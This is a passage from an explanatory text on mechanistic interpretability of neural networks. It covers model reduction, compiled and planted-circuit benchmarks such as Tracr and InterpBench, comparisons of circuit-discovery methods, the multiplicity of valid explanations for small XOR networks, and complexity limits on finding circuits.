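y(t) = 0.99(1 − e^(−t/1000)) + 0.01(1 − e^(−t))

where t is in microseconds. The second term settles almost at once and never exceeds 0.01. An engineer who can accept an error of that size can drop it and describe the circuit with one variable instead of two.

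Neuroscientists did something similar with detailed simulations of neurons in the rat cortex. Each simulated neuron had thousands of parameters for its shape and electrical properties, and received input through thousands of synapses, its connections from other neurons. The researchers studied one situation, in which something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They grouped the synapses by their distance from the cell body, how recently they had been active, and whether they excited or inhibited the neuron. They then searched for the weights that best predicted when it would fire:

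net input = Σ (weight for distance) × (weight for time since activity)

probability of firing = f(net input − penalty for having just fired)

The sum runs over the active synapses, with separate weights for excitatory and inhibitory ones. Where and when the neuron's inputs arrived, and whether it had fired recently, were enough to predict its firing with 97% accuracy. Inputs more than about half a millimetre from the cell body contributed little. Seven simulated neurons with very different shapes and electrical properties all fitted the same description, with slightly different weights.

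An accuracy figure like this needs a baseline. If a neuron fires in 3% of time steps, a model that always predicts silence is also right 97% of the time. The agreement between seven neurons is therefore better evidence that the description captures something general. The description applies only to this situation, however, and needs more features when a rat actively moves its whiskers.

The project resembles model reduction in engineering, but it seems to have developed within neuroscience. Its final formula is a generalised linear model, a standard statistical tool. The researchers suggested applying the approach to language models but had not yet tried it.

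Interpretability researchers have reduced parts of networks. Ten directions were enough for the final step of addition modulo 113, and six held most of the character count in the line-breaking study. Feucht and colleagues used a method that searches directly for a small set of directions. It looks for a table R, with one column for each direction, such that the replacement

new activation = old activation + R(Rᵀ × other activation − Rᵀ × old activation)

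changes the model's answer as predicted. The "other activation" comes from a different prompt. To move the month from one question to another, eight directions in the residual stream were enough. This shows that those directions carry the month, but the rest of the model still has to do the calculation. The neuron's three features, in contrast, replaced the whole simulation in the situation studied.

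A closer equivalent of model reduction would be to replace a language model with a short formula that works for one kind of situation. Developers train small networks to imitate large ones, but the small network's weights are no easier to read. Even a good reduction might not reveal the original mechanism. For example, "add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59" exactly describes what both the clock and the pizza algorithm compute, but it leaves out how they compute it, which is what researchers disagree about.

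## Do the methods find the right answer when it is known?

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms is hard to settle partly because training set the weights, so there is no known answer to check against. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network that runs an algorithm they chose. Such a network serves the same purpose as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor but is closer to what interpretability researchers study. Lindsay's worry that systems with known answers tend to be unusually tidy still applies.

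### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns it into a layer of ordinary units. A select-aggregate operation averages a value over chosen positions and becomes an attention head.

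One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1, then averages the marks up to each position:

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
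3. Translate each operation into units or an attention head, using a library of handmade parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Fill in the tables of weights.

For this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

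Compiled weights are easy to read. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to recover programs from their compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original. But compiled networks are unusual, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A method that fails under superposition can therefore still do well on them, and a method designed for ordinary networks may do badly for reasons that don't matter elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not a full validation.

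The researchers tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer numbers. The "x" program needed only 6 numbers instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. The original used a separate direction for each position in the sorted list, whereas the compressed network seemed to represent the position by the size of a single number. The program therefore could no longer be relied on to check an explanation of how the network sorts.

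### Planting a circuit by training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a network to follow a known circuit instead of writing its weights directly. They assign each part of the circuit to a component of the network, then patch both in the same way. If replacing a variable in the circuit changes the circuit's answer from 3 to 5, replacing the matching component's activation should change the network's answer from 3 to 5 too. Training penalises any difference between the two answers.

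Patching only the assigned components during training is not enough, because components without an assigned role can still affect the output. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 and one component computes this correctly, while two others add x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so the network passes every test of the assigned component, but patching one of the other two changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the unassigned components during training and penalise any effect on the output.

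Of the 86 networks, 85 come from compiled programs and one comes from a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names. Their weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. But each network is small and does only one task, unlike a language model.

Even here, the known answer depends on how one removes a component. Only components in the planted circuit had a noticeable effect under mean ablation, but some others also did under zero ablation. In one network, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Training had made the outside components nearly constant on the task's inputs, but the rest of the network could still depend on those constant values, as with unit *a* in the earlier example.

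### How well do methods find the planted circuit?

Several programs search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and discarding it if the output hardly changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections, and a more accurate version, EAP-IG, uses gradients at several points. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

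In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG performed about equally well. They also found that ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, although those two had looked similar in tests on circuits that people had found by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* repeated the comparison in 2026 on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives the medians.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
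|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

AUROC is the chance that a random connection from the planted circuit ranks above a random connection outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For precision and recall, each method could select no more connections than the planted circuit contains. Precision is the share of the selected connections that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the method selected.

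AUROC makes the methods look better than they are because most connections are easy to rule out. Suppose that a network has 1,000 connections and 50 of them form the circuit. A method ranks 25 correct connections first, then 25 wrong ones, then the other 25 correct ones. Its AUROC is

1 − (25 × 25) / (50 × 950) = 0.987

but half of its top 50 are wrong. In the real comparison, even ACDC missed over 40% of the typical planted circuit. These networks were also small, with at most 1,520 connections.

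The ranking also depends on the scoring. EAP-IG came first when the researchers calculated AUROC from only ten circuit sizes. They discarded 48 of the 84 InterpBench networks made from programs because the networks' circuits duplicated others, and one more because it was defective. An average over the full collection would count some circuits many times.

After finding a circuit, a researcher still has to explain it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models the planted circuits and let them observe each component, propose a role for it and test that role with ablation or patching. The best model for sorting components into five categories was right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best model for describing the tasks was right 83%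 of the time. The models were worse at describing components in writing, where the best score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses but then designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. The circuits had fewer than two components on average, so this was an easy test, though newer models may well do better.

For ordinary language models, nobody has an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore mainly score a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it preserves:

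faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

This is like the earlier measure of how much of the gap between two prompts a patch closes. The "empty circuit" is the model with every component patched. EAP-style methods and trained masks did best. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's original units for locating a chosen variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits further.

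A circuit can be faithful, meaning that it preserves the network's behaviour, without being the planted one. In the 2026 comparison, subnetwork probing on connections and a neural network trained to recognise circuits found the planted connections about equally well, but the circuits from subnetwork probing were much more faithful, averaging 0.95 against 0.82.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

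In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that gives the half adder's sum digit. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

The researchers ran each subset of units and connections on its own. Of these circuits, 85 always gave the right answer. The researchers then tried to interpret each unit in these 85 circuits as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activations on one side as 0 and on the other as 1. An interpretation was valid if each gate's output followed from the outputs of the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

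A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two. Let

u₁ = ReLU(A + B)

u₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1)

output = 3u₁ − 2u₂

| A | B | u₁ | u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

u₁ and u₂ each act as an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and as an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. XOR is "OR but not AND", so a researcher can call u₁ the OR gate and u₂ the AND gate, or the reverse, and either account fits the whole table.

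Patching can show whether u₁ is the OR gate or the AND gate. Suppose the input is 0, 1 and we replace u₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1 if the output threshold is 0.5. If u₁ is the OR gate, the output should be 1, because OR is 1 for both 0, 1 and 1, 1. If u₁ were the AND gate, the output should have changed to 0.

Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test in their other search. They started from an algorithm, looked for units that might hold its intermediate values, and kept a match only if patching the network always had the same effect as changing the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In another network trained on XOR, they tried 56 logical formulas and four passed.

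Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from the circuit-first search from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the algorithm-first search from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

Some of this variety is less serious than it sounds, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. Cutting out the rest of the network is also a form of zero ablation, which often gives different results from other replacements. But if two algorithms both pass every patching test, patching can't determine which one the network uses.

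The problem seems milder in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of a specific group of units in each of several language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that paraphrasing the prompts can produce a substantially different circuit.

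*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. This is possible because different sets of components can add the same total to the correct logit. If four components add 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two. A large network has so many combinations of components that many totals must be nearly equal, and small differences don't change the answer if the correct logit is well above the others. Circuits with equal totals on one task can still differ in other ways, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

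### Stricter tests or several explanations?

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Researchers could require it to cover all of the network's internal states, and could leave out a component only after showing that it has no effect. They could also require several independent kinds of evidence. Choosing the smallest circuit would be simpler, but in these experiments it did not narrow the explanations to one, and a difference of one unit is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

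The other response is to accept several explanations as long as each makes useful predictions. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

This is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything a researcher wants to predict. The two accounts of the small XOR network both predict the intact network's behaviour perfectly, but they disagree about which unit is the AND gate. That matters to an engineer who wants to turn XOR into OR by removing the AND gate. Setting u₂ to zero gives outputs of 0, 3, 3 and 6, which is OR. An engineer who believed that u₁ was the AND gate would set u₁ to zero and get 0, −2, −2 and −6, which count as 0 for every input. Before accepting several rival explanations, researchers should therefore look for an experiment for which they predict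 different results.

### Questions that are hard in the worst case

A large network has too many circuits to check them all, and complexity theory limits how well any algorithm can find the best one without doing so. In 2019, the neuroscientist Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy proved that, unless P = NP, the most complete kinds of understanding of a neural circuit can require a number of experiments that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of neurons. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham extended this kind of analysis to artificial networks and many definitions of a circuit. They proved that finding the smallest set of units that can produce a given output is intractable in general, as are many related problems about ablation and patching. Some are intractable even if an approximate answer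 will do.

A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. A network has five units, and its output is 1 if any of them is active. The units respond to four test inputs as follows:

| Unit | Active on inputs |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 |
| Q | 3, 4 |
| R | 1, 3 |
| S | 2 |
| T | 4 |

The intact network outputs 1 for all four inputs, and the smallest circuit that does the same consists of units P and Q. Finding it means choosing the fewest units that together cover every input. This is the set cover problem, for which no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP.

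Finding a circuit from which no further unit can be removed is much easier. A search can go through the units in order and drop each one that the others can replace. It drops P because R and S cover inputs 1 and 2, and Q because R and T cover inputs 3 and 4. R, S and T are now all necessary, so they stay. This takes five tests, but the circuit has three units instead of two. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some modest goals of this kind are tractable. ACDC works similarly, removing one connection at a time.

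These results show that any fast algorithm will fail on some networks, but those may not include the networks that training produces. Satisfiability is also intractable in the worst case unless P = NP, yet chip engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to prove that two large adders are equivalent, which works because adders have a regular structure. Whether trained networks have enough structure is an empirical question, and the planted circuits can't settle it because people designed them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

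### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists learned to split the question "how does it work?" into several. They describe five gaps between an observation and an explanation, and add that how researchers measure something affects all five.

In an invented example, the output of an attention head in a language model differs between "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table", and ablating the head often makes the model continue the second text with "is" instead of "are". A researcher concludes that the head copies the subject's number to the verb.

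The head may be the wrong level of description. The signal might occupy one direction in the head's output, or be spread over several heads. The researcher should therefore test the choice of a head by checking whether part of the head is enough, or whether a group of heads predicts the verb better.

The difference between the outputs shows only that the head encodes number. The ablation might also have removed something else that the verb depends on. As in the earlier experiments on encoded and used information, the researcher should change only the number from plural to singular and check whether the verb becomes singular too.

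Even if the verb does follow, this shows only that the head has a causal effect, and its role remains uncertain. It might copy number from the subject, or it might strengthen a number signal that another component had already copied. If it copies, it should attend to "keys", and changing "table" to "tables" should make little difference. Blocking its access to "keys" should also remove the number signal from its output. A head that only strengthens a signal already present at "table" should still output that signal when its access to "keys" is blocked.

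Even if the head does copy number, the researcher still has to find out how it works with other components. A second head might copy the same information independently, or might work only after receiving it from the first. The researcher can distinguish these possibilities by patching each head alone and then both, while recording the signal between them. Li and colleagues did something similar when they silenced part of the mouse premotor cortex in one hemisphere or in both.

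Finally, the finding might hold for only one network. If the researcher trains the model again, a different head may do the copying, or the model may match verbs to subjects in another way. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. The networks may therefore share a more abstract description than the one the researcher started with, which again raises the question of which level of description is right.

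Known answers can also help test methods that compare networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make altered versions of each network by changing only components outside its circuit, then compare the networks' activations. If the algorithms match, an altered version of one network should resemble the other network about as often as it resembles its own original.

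Researchers calibrated a method for scoring how similar two networks' algorithms are, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used six handwritten algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the two that count. On a task that requires choosing between two names, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of models, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If a small model and a large one score high when compared, researchers could study the small one instead, although they would still have to explain it.
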